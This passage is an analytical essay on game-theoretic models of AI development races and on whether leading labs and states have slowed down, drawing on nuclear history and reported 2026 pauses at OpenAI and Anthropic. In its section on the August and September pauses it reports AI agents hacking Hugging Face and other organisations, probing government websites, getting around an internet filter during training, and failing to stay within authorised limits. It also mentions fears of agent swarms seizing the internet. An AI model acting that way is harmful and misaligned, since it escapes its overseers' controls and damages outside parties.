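A leader that considers slowing down has to guess how its rivals will respond, and the rivals have to guess what the leader will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. Several researchers have used it to build simple models of technology races and study how the length of a lead affects risk. They look for an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where nobody would gain by changing only their own. The percentages below come from invented inputs, so they show how a lead affects risk but are not forecasts.

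### How a lead pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

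A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a losing team, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it takes too many precautions, the follower can overtake it by taking fewer. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

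s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

A lead of 1 in this model equals the capability that a developer gives up by taking complete precautions. If those precautions take six months, the delay Aschenbrenner has in mind, then a lead of 1 is a lead of six months.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
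|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Δ = 0.33) | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 months (Δ = 0.33) | 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 7 months (Δ = 1.17) | 1 | 100% | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower gets 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33 if it stays behind. To overtake, it would need a safety level just below 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.33, so it gains nothing by trying. Halving enmity here improves safety as much as doubling the lead would.

The result supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a two-month lead is dangerous, but in the model, a two-year lead is much longer than necessary. Six months would be enough at any level of enmity, because a rival that skipped every precaution still couldn't catch up. This assumes that six months of precautions would remove all the risk, and that the leader knows this in advance.

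### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less about each other. They assumed that each team's capability is random, between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 2 and enmity of 1, their formulas give the following average risks.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
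| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would change who wins. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If teams know everyone's capability, even a very strong leader cuts corners when the runner-up is close behind.

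The 42% risk for two teams is an average over very different races. In a quarter of them, the lead is at least 1 and there is no risk, while the rest have an average risk of about 56%. Revealing a lead is therefore reassuring if the lead is long but dangerous if it is short.

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability

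exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)].

The number m measures decisiveness, or how reliably a better performance wins. A state whose precautions leave it ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m = 1 and 95% if m = 6. When m is very large, luck no longer matters and the leader's safety level is again Δ/e.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting corners on safety then improves a side's odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is good for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In an example with enmity of 0.9, open information is riskier than private information only if decisiveness (m) is above 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering that one side is far ahead outweighs the danger of discovering that the two are close.

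Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers still have to find an idea that works. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible. Spending rose sharply, and in 1945 the Americans tested the bomb although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The war was also an obvious reason for the haste. But if this pattern is general, an AI race would become more dangerous as developers became more certain how to reach superintelligence.

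The model can also cover a race in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. The winner's own carelessness then accounts for only part of the added risk, and the loser's carelessness can ruin the victory. If the two states contribute equally to safety, neither knows its own or the other's capability, and enmity is 0.9, the safety level falls by 45%, provided it was originally below its maximum. This version resembles AI development more closely than one with a single final test, since both American and Chinese companies would be running powerful systems before anyone won.

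### A rival that is almost close enough

Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies that a longer lead never makes a race more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a more complicated result with a model in which each state can, in every period, deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. The most powerful version of the technology is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A state that starts behind may catch up by chance.

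If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard is too weak to have much hope of winning even by being reckless, it does not gamble unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than a tie. But a capable laggard that would hate to lose may gamble while it is behind. The race then becomes safer if it catches up, because it has a reasonable chance of winning without gambling.

Gradually lengthening the American lead could make a hostile China more reckless as the race goes from a tie to a moderate lead, although a much longer lead might persuade China to give up. We don't know which effect a lead of several months would have.

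Making the technology safer can have a similarly uneven effect. In one example with enmity of 0.3, each attempt to use the most powerful version carries a chance of disaster. If that chance is below about 17%, both sides always use the most powerful version available to them, but if it is above about 20%, they can settle on never using it. Safety research that reduced the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall risk, because both sides would start using a version they had previously avoided. Further improvements would eventually lower the overall risk. A leader that uses its lead for safety work but stops before the chance of disaster has fallen far enough might therefore do harm, particularly if its rivals learn the same methods.

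A leader could also use its advantage to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When technological supremacy is very valuable, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. Presumably the leader has little to offer if it is barely ahead and little reason to share if it is far ahead.

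### Two firms and a safety threshold

Amodei's call for the industry to slow down raised the question of whether companies would do so without being forced. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) tried to answer it later that month in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They model firms that care only about profit but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in institutions' readiness for AI, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a risk, which may grow with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means staying on the threshold by developing at speed g.

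If safety advances half as fast as a racing firm (g = 0.5), a firm that starts on the threshold and races for 12 months ends up six months of development above it. If the firm then pauses, the threshold takes another 12 months to catch up. The danger shrinks only gradually during the pause, because the firm's existing systems are still ahead of what people know how to control.

A firm's profit is

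exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β. Each firm therefore gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together. Whether they race depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant level of risk that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the changing risk they actually face.

| Effective hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
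|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race. Lasting pacing from a tie on the threshold is impossible. |
| Between the two limits | They may both race or both pace. |
| Above (1 − g)α | They can pace, but unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. |

The lower limit is each firm's net loss when both slow down. Its own progress falls by 1 − g, which reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α, but its rival's slower progress restores (1 − g)β. If the danger is smaller than this net loss, both firms prefer to race. A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α, so the danger has to be greater before a firm will do that.

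Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The hazard lies between the limits of 0.5 and 1, so both pacing and racing are possible outcomes. Two firms that start level on the threshold each get 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both pace and 0.34 if both race, but neither can bring about the better outcome alone. In the break-even calculation for the United States and China, both countries could end up worse off in much the same way.

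### A leader that waits

Under the pacing strategy, if one firm is ahead, the follower races until it catches up. The leader slows down, either immediately or after racing a little further. If the leader is above the threshold, it pauses until the threshold or the follower reaches it. If it is on the threshold, it advances at the threshold's speed. Once the firms are level and back on the threshold, they pace together.

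In the same example, a leader starts on the threshold with a small lead of 0.1. By slowing down at once, it gets

- 0.370 per unit of initial profit if the follower catches up and then paces too;
- 0.340 if the follower catches up and keeps racing.

If both firms race from the start, the leader's payoff is 0.345, so it will give up its lead for lasting restraint but not for a short delay.

In Aschenbrenner's plan the leader slows down and stays ahead, but here it lets its rival catch up, and a longer lead can make it less willing to do so. With a lead of 0.5 in the same example, slowing down at once is worth only 0.337 to the leader, even if the follower later paces, so the leader would rather race forever. If it slowed down, its profits would stay flat until the follower caught up, whereas they would grow from the start if both firms raced. A government that cared more about survival than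 profit might still choose to slow down.

The distance from the threshold also matters. If safety is far behind, pausing means losing growth for a long time while existing systems are still dangerous, so the leader prefers to keep racing. Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. Pessimists about alignment would say safety is already far behind, in which case the restraint in this model may come too late.

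### Hidden progress

Companies often use a new model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag L, during which a firm's progress is invisible to its rival and affects neither profits nor risk. The firms can still sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if they catch each other cheating, but a cheat has time to get ahead before anyone responds. Its secret lead is

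L × (1 − g).

With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, that is three months' worth of development. The longer the lag, the more a firm can gain by cheating.

If the hazard is low, firms won't pace even with a very short lag, and if it is high enough, they can pace with any lag. In between, pacing breaks down when the lag exceeds some maximum. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the other figures are as before, that maximum is about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is 0.6, the maximum is only about 0.09, because firms that are less afraid of disaster are more tempted to cheat.

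This is a good argument for letting outside evaluators see companies' unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do in September 2026. It also suggests that a secret national project would be hard to combine with pacing, since a rival would have to assume the worst about what it couldn't see. But outside evaluators help only if the rival believes them, and an American evaluator's report might not convince the Chinese government.

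### When the size of the catastrophe doesn't matter

Greater danger makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that making the catastrophe worse may not deter anyone in a race for a single prize.

Two countries are ready to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability p the system is safe, and the winner gets a prize V while the other country gets nothing. Otherwise both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The choices are worth

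deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − p)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever pV is greater than I. For example, if p = 0.8, V = 25 and I = 10, then pV is 20, so deploying first is better.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Value of deploying first | Value of letting the rival deploy |
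|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | −20 |
| 1,000 | −190 | −200 |

Deploying first is better by 10 in both rows, although both countries would get 0 if nobody deployed. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which countries deploy first even though they expect to lose by it. It runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when the loss is 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore makes deploying more harmful but no less likely.

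Tan's race differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive as long as its rival doesn't attack either. In the race, a country that waits is exposed to the same disaster as one that doesn't. Tan concludes that even a serious but survivable AI accident would probably not stop the race unless it led governments to change the rewards.

A country has a stronger incentive to race if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the advantage of deploying first rises from 10 to 20 when a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and to 110 when the loss is 1,000. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason such a country has to race, and both countries can believe they are the more careful one at the same time. American claims that Chinese laboratories are careless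 could strengthen the incentive to race even if they are true.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other deploys. Suppose instead that restraint by one country has some chance q of leading to nobody deploying. Waiting is then worth −(1 − q)(1 − p)D. In the example, waiting becomes the better choice when q is above 50% if the loss from a catastrophe is 100, but when q is above only 5% if the loss is 1,000. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal once restraint has even a small chance of working. An accident that persuaded both governments to take restraint seriously could stop the race.

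In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two countries choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. Cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan acknowledges the contrast with this model and assumes instead that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep racing.

One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 100, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would delay deployment until deploying was worthwhile for the two countries combined. This has much the same effect as reducing enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because countries take fewer risks when losing is less bad.

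### Where the models differ

In a race for a single prize, the leader can be cautious if its lead puts the prize out of the laggard's reach. This holds in Armstrong and colleagues' model when information is open, and in Stafford and colleagues' model the weakest laggards don't gamble either. Tan adds that the leader has to be able to verify its lead. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could stop and weigh the danger properly. But a laggard that learned the leader was close to finishing might suddenly deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

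In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms compete without end and earn profits continuously, and a leader gives up profit growth for as long as it waits. Anthropic's picture of the contest with China, in which no one ever wins for good, is closer to this model, while Aschenbrenner's is closer to a race for a single prize. Someone who accepts Anthropic's picture therefore has less reason to expect a long lead to make the leader slow down.

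The models also differ in how the racers weigh a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also counted the harm to society. Governments might count it, but they may also care more than companies do about losing to a rival. Tan's countries do count the catastrophe, but they think they can't prevent it by waiting. Their decision to race does depend on the probability of success. If it fell from 80% to 40%, the smallest prize worth racing for would double from 12.5 to 25.

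The disagreement about information is partly due to timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single choice, so it can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how many corners to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep observing each other and can respond to cheating. Openness is therefore more likely to help while rivals can still change what they do, and more likely to do harm just before the end of a close race.

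None of these models captures how alignment research would probably work if AI systems did most of it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can increase safety by giving up part of its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at a fixed speed, and a leader can't speed it up by moving compute from capability research to alignment. If more capable systems speed up safety research, racing is less dangerous than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies, and pausing is less useful. In the extreme case where all safety progress required stronger systems, a pause would leave the distance to the threshold unchanged.

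The effect of a lead on safety also depends on how it was gained. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chance determines who is ahead, so nobody has to take risks to get there. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can pull ahead of a rival that stays on the safety threshold only by going above the threshold itself. With g = 0.5, a year of racing puts the firm six months of development ahead of the rival and equally far above the threshold. If it then pauses for a year, both the threshold and the rival catch up, so the firm uses its whole lead to undo the danger it created by racing. A lead gained by slowing the rival down, for example through export controls, does not create this danger.

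## Whether those ahead have slowed down

A lead makes development safer only if the leader uses some of it for caution. Game theory can show when caution would be in the leader's interest, but not what real leaders do. Aschenbrenner's evidence of what they do comes from the history of nuclear weapons, and there have been several cases at AI companies since February 2026.

### The nuclear precedent

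Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence first and then make the rest of the world follow safety rules. In Situational Awareness he argues that the United States did much the same with nuclear weapons. It offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs, and backed the offer with its military power. He calls this the only path "that's been shown to work".

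The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists were far from building one. The project continued at full speed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb about ten weeks later. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the project at the end of 1944. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that many who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan or worried about their careers.

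The Manhattan Project started because of Germany and continued after Germany was no longer a competitor. This is only weak evidence that AI developers would also keep going, though. The United States was still at war, and nobody needed a pause to learn how to control the bomb. While the rest of the work went on, physicists could calculate whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Developers who feared losing control of a superintelligence would have a stronger reason to stop.

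From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. This four-year lead was twice as long as the one Aschenbrenner wants. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activities, including uranium mining. Inspectors would look for violations, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own programme while the Americans were still armed. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year.

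The United States kept building bombs in the meantime. It tested two in the Pacific during the talks, and by official figures its stockpile grew from 9 in 1946 to 170 in 1949. A few months after the first Soviet test, President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

The Baruch Plan somewhat supports Aschenbrenner's view, because a leader did offer to give up a monopoly. But it also resembles the deal he wants to offer China once an American victory is certain. He expects China to accept because it will know it can't win. The Soviet government refused the Baruch Plan and had its own bomb three years later. Aschenbrenner could reply that a few atomic bombs gave the United States much less power than superintelligence would. If so, the American monopoly is weak evidence about AI, and he can't use it as a precedent.

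The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968, nineteen years after the American monopoly ended. Five countries had tested bombs by then. The United States and the Soviet Union had drafted the treaty together, so it was closer to a bargain between rivals who wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb than to rules imposed by a dominant leader. The American stockpile had peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, so the treaty did not follow a period of American restraint.

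Aschenbrenner can answer that American power later upheld the treaty. The United States protected allies such as Japan and West Germany, so they had less need for their own bombs, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963. This is good evidence that a powerful country can help keep a weapon from spreading to weaker ones. But using a lead for safety requires the leader itself to slow down, and the United States did not do that in its four years as the only nuclear power.

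### A pledge that came to depend on the lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more dangerous. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

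The reasoning is close to Aschenbrenner's, since Anthropic no longer promises to stop when it is barely ahead. This supports his claim that close competition discourages caution. It is weaker evidence for his claim that a company with a comfortable lead would use it to be more cautious. Such a lead may also be rare, because first place changes so often.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless both paused some of their work later in the year, when neither had a comfortable lead over the other.

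In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had responded with a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepared its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

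The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter meant to block its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

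News broke on 28 September that OpenAI was also holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

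Shelving a finished model is different from pausing training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that when companies only delay releases, capabilities keep growing at the same rate. OpenAI loses sales while it holds a model back, but its researchers could still learn from it.

After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It allowed its other training to continue.

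These companies were ahead of China but not clearly ahead of each other. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thought in mid-September that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and beating OpenAI "at its own game". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto sees two American companies dominating the frontier and doubts that others will catch up. OpenAI therefore had a strong competitor both times it paused. Aschenbrenner expects a country with a two-month lead to race "no holds barred", which implies that OpenAI would have kept going.

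The incidents explain the August and September pauses better than any lead does. OpenAI was about as far ahead in June, before the break-in, but did not announce a comparable pause then. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI also had reasons besides safety to act, such as its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. A government that found a problem in a secret programme would face less of this pressure.

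We know less about whether rivals took advantage of OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash the same month. Both companies must have trained these models largely before the pause began, so this shows only that rivals kept releasing models. The order of the leading companies also changes too often for the effect of a few weeks' pause to be visible.

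*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for DeepSeek's models and expects AI to match him at it within a year. He saw no point in slowing down the company's training, because he thinks other companies would develop the same models and end his career anyway. He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI cheaply, so an American pause might give him more reason to hurry.

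### Amodei's call for pacing

In the week before Amodei called for a slowdown, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly think they can't safely slow the race on their own, and so want governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

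Amodei made the fullest proposal on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents might use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet.

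His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
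3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Today's models have faults that researchers can learn from. If he is right, it matters when a leader uses its lead, and a pause a few years ago would have wasted it.

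Amodei says the democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He therefore also wants to protect that lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington for much the same restrictions on chips, chipmaking equipment and overseas data centres that Anthropic had proposed in May.

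A delay of a year or two is hard to get from this rule. Suppose the American lead is 12 months, near the top of the range that Amodei usually sees. At half speed, American companies would take 24 months to make 12 months' worth of progress, and by then China would have caught up. They would have delayed by 12 months, the same as if they had stopped completely for a year. As long as China's pace stays the same, the delay can't exceed the lead without China overtaking them, however they spread it out.

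However, if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones might slow down too, because they would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely. The lead might therefore last longer than in the simple calculation.

Amodei argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits with China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons. More ambitious ones might include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. But he fears a catastrophic swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months. If both forecasts are right, the lead will be longest well after he most wants to slow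 down.

It is also unclear whether Amodei is offering to give anything up. He writes that coordinated pacing would provide time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If all American companies slow down equally, the one in front stays in front. Karpf stresses that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when it made the proposal, and he doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established companies. This doesn't make the proposal insincere or wrong, but a leading company that asks everyone to slow down hasn't yet shown that it would give up its own lead.

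Bauschard sees a contradiction in the passage on China. When Amodei writes about safety, he warns that AI could escape human control, but when he writes about China, he imagines AI as an obedient weapon that Beijing could use to dominate democracies. Amodei partly addresses this by saying that Chinese projects will also risk misalignment and would be a military danger only if they avoided it. The objection has more force against the American side of the argument, since the United States could also lose control of its own systems.

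### The replies

Several industry leaders agreed with Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators as well, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan, and Musk didn't commit to any specific policy. A company can also admit evaluators without slowing down.

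On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay supports the view that companies can be careful without an agreement, but a company can delay a launch while it trains its next model.

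Trump rejected the idea. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as calling the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States. Altman answered indirectly, according to Alberto, by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook because it proposed restricting China's access to technology. Amodei needs the restrictions to protect the lead that leaves room for a slowdown, but they also make it harder to get Chinese cooperation for his third step.

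### A delay without an incident

The best test so far came on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic was holding back its next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay applies to pre-training, the first stage of training, and will last until at least January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had caused the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

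Anthropic was at or near the front and acted before anything went wrong, so its delay is closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind than any earlier pause. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest competitor by three months, six weeks would be about half of its lead.

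The six-week delay probably sets Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, points out that Anthropic is continuing its research and development. Researchers can keep looking for better methods while the training run waits, and then use them when it starts. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

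Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to develop later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company continues it throughout the transition to superhuman AI, because every new generation would have to wait. His median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that starts with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

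Even these longer delays seem small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, which tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks and then continued at that rate, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as at the earlier rate (2 × 46/52).

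The delay also did Anthropic little harm in the stock market. Its shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently didn't think the company was giving up its position. This is encouraging for anyone who wants more such delays, though we would expect the same reaction if investors thought the delay would hardly slow the company down.

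Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but he concedes that leading has a downside for safety, because "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that a company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei admits, so staying in front may not be worth the extra speed. He adds that companies haven't given their evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A leader that speeds up its rivals for years and then pauses for six weeks may well leave everyone with less time than if it had never tried to lead.

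### How much follows from so few cases

Two companies made nearly all of these pauses, and outsiders hear only about what companies choose or have to disclose. According to KTVU, Google reported in September, only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Companies may have paused at other times, or decided against pausing, without saying so publicly.

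The cases suggest that a serious incident can make a company stop for a few weeks even when a competitor is close, so Aschenbrenner is probably too pessimistic about tight races, at least while the danger is visible and the competitor has had similar accidents. The cases give less support to his hope that a longer lead would produce more caution. Anthropic's November delay fits that hope, but it was short and most of the company's research continued. The United States did not slow down in the 1940s, when it had a four-year lead.

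The American lead over China may still have made it easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to pause for a few weeks, since they knew that no Chinese company would overtake them in that time. We can't separate this from the effect of the incidents, because the lead was there throughout. A better test would be whether a developer at least a year ahead stopped for months after finding a problem in a secret internal test. As far as outsiders know, no AI developer has yet been in that position.

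## How seeking a lead can bring on conflict

A country far enough ahead to stop work for months might also frighten its rivals. A rival that falls behind can try to catch up, steal the leader's work, sabotage it or go to war. Theft, sabotage and war become more tempting as catching up becomes less likely.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take two assumptions from the case for racing and ask what else follows from them:

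1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. Governments know this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

The first assumption holds only if AI brings a sudden leap in military power. If AI improved armies only gradually, other states could build similar systems or interfere in time.

If both assumptions are true, even an unfinished American project threatens China's survival, and Chinese leaders have a reason to stop it. Without starting a full-scale war, they could target data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would not risk its cities by escalating. They would have to act early, because by assumption nothing could deter the United States once it had superintelligence.

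The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. A machine that could defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. The assumptions also make loss of control more likely, because only very fast progress would put one country so far ahead, and fast progress leaves little time to develop new safety methods. If the United States avoided both dangers, whoever controlled the machine would still have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the American army.

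Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and each causes trouble for the racers:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no rival to beat.
- The United States might hide its progress. This is unlikely, because a rival can watch power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
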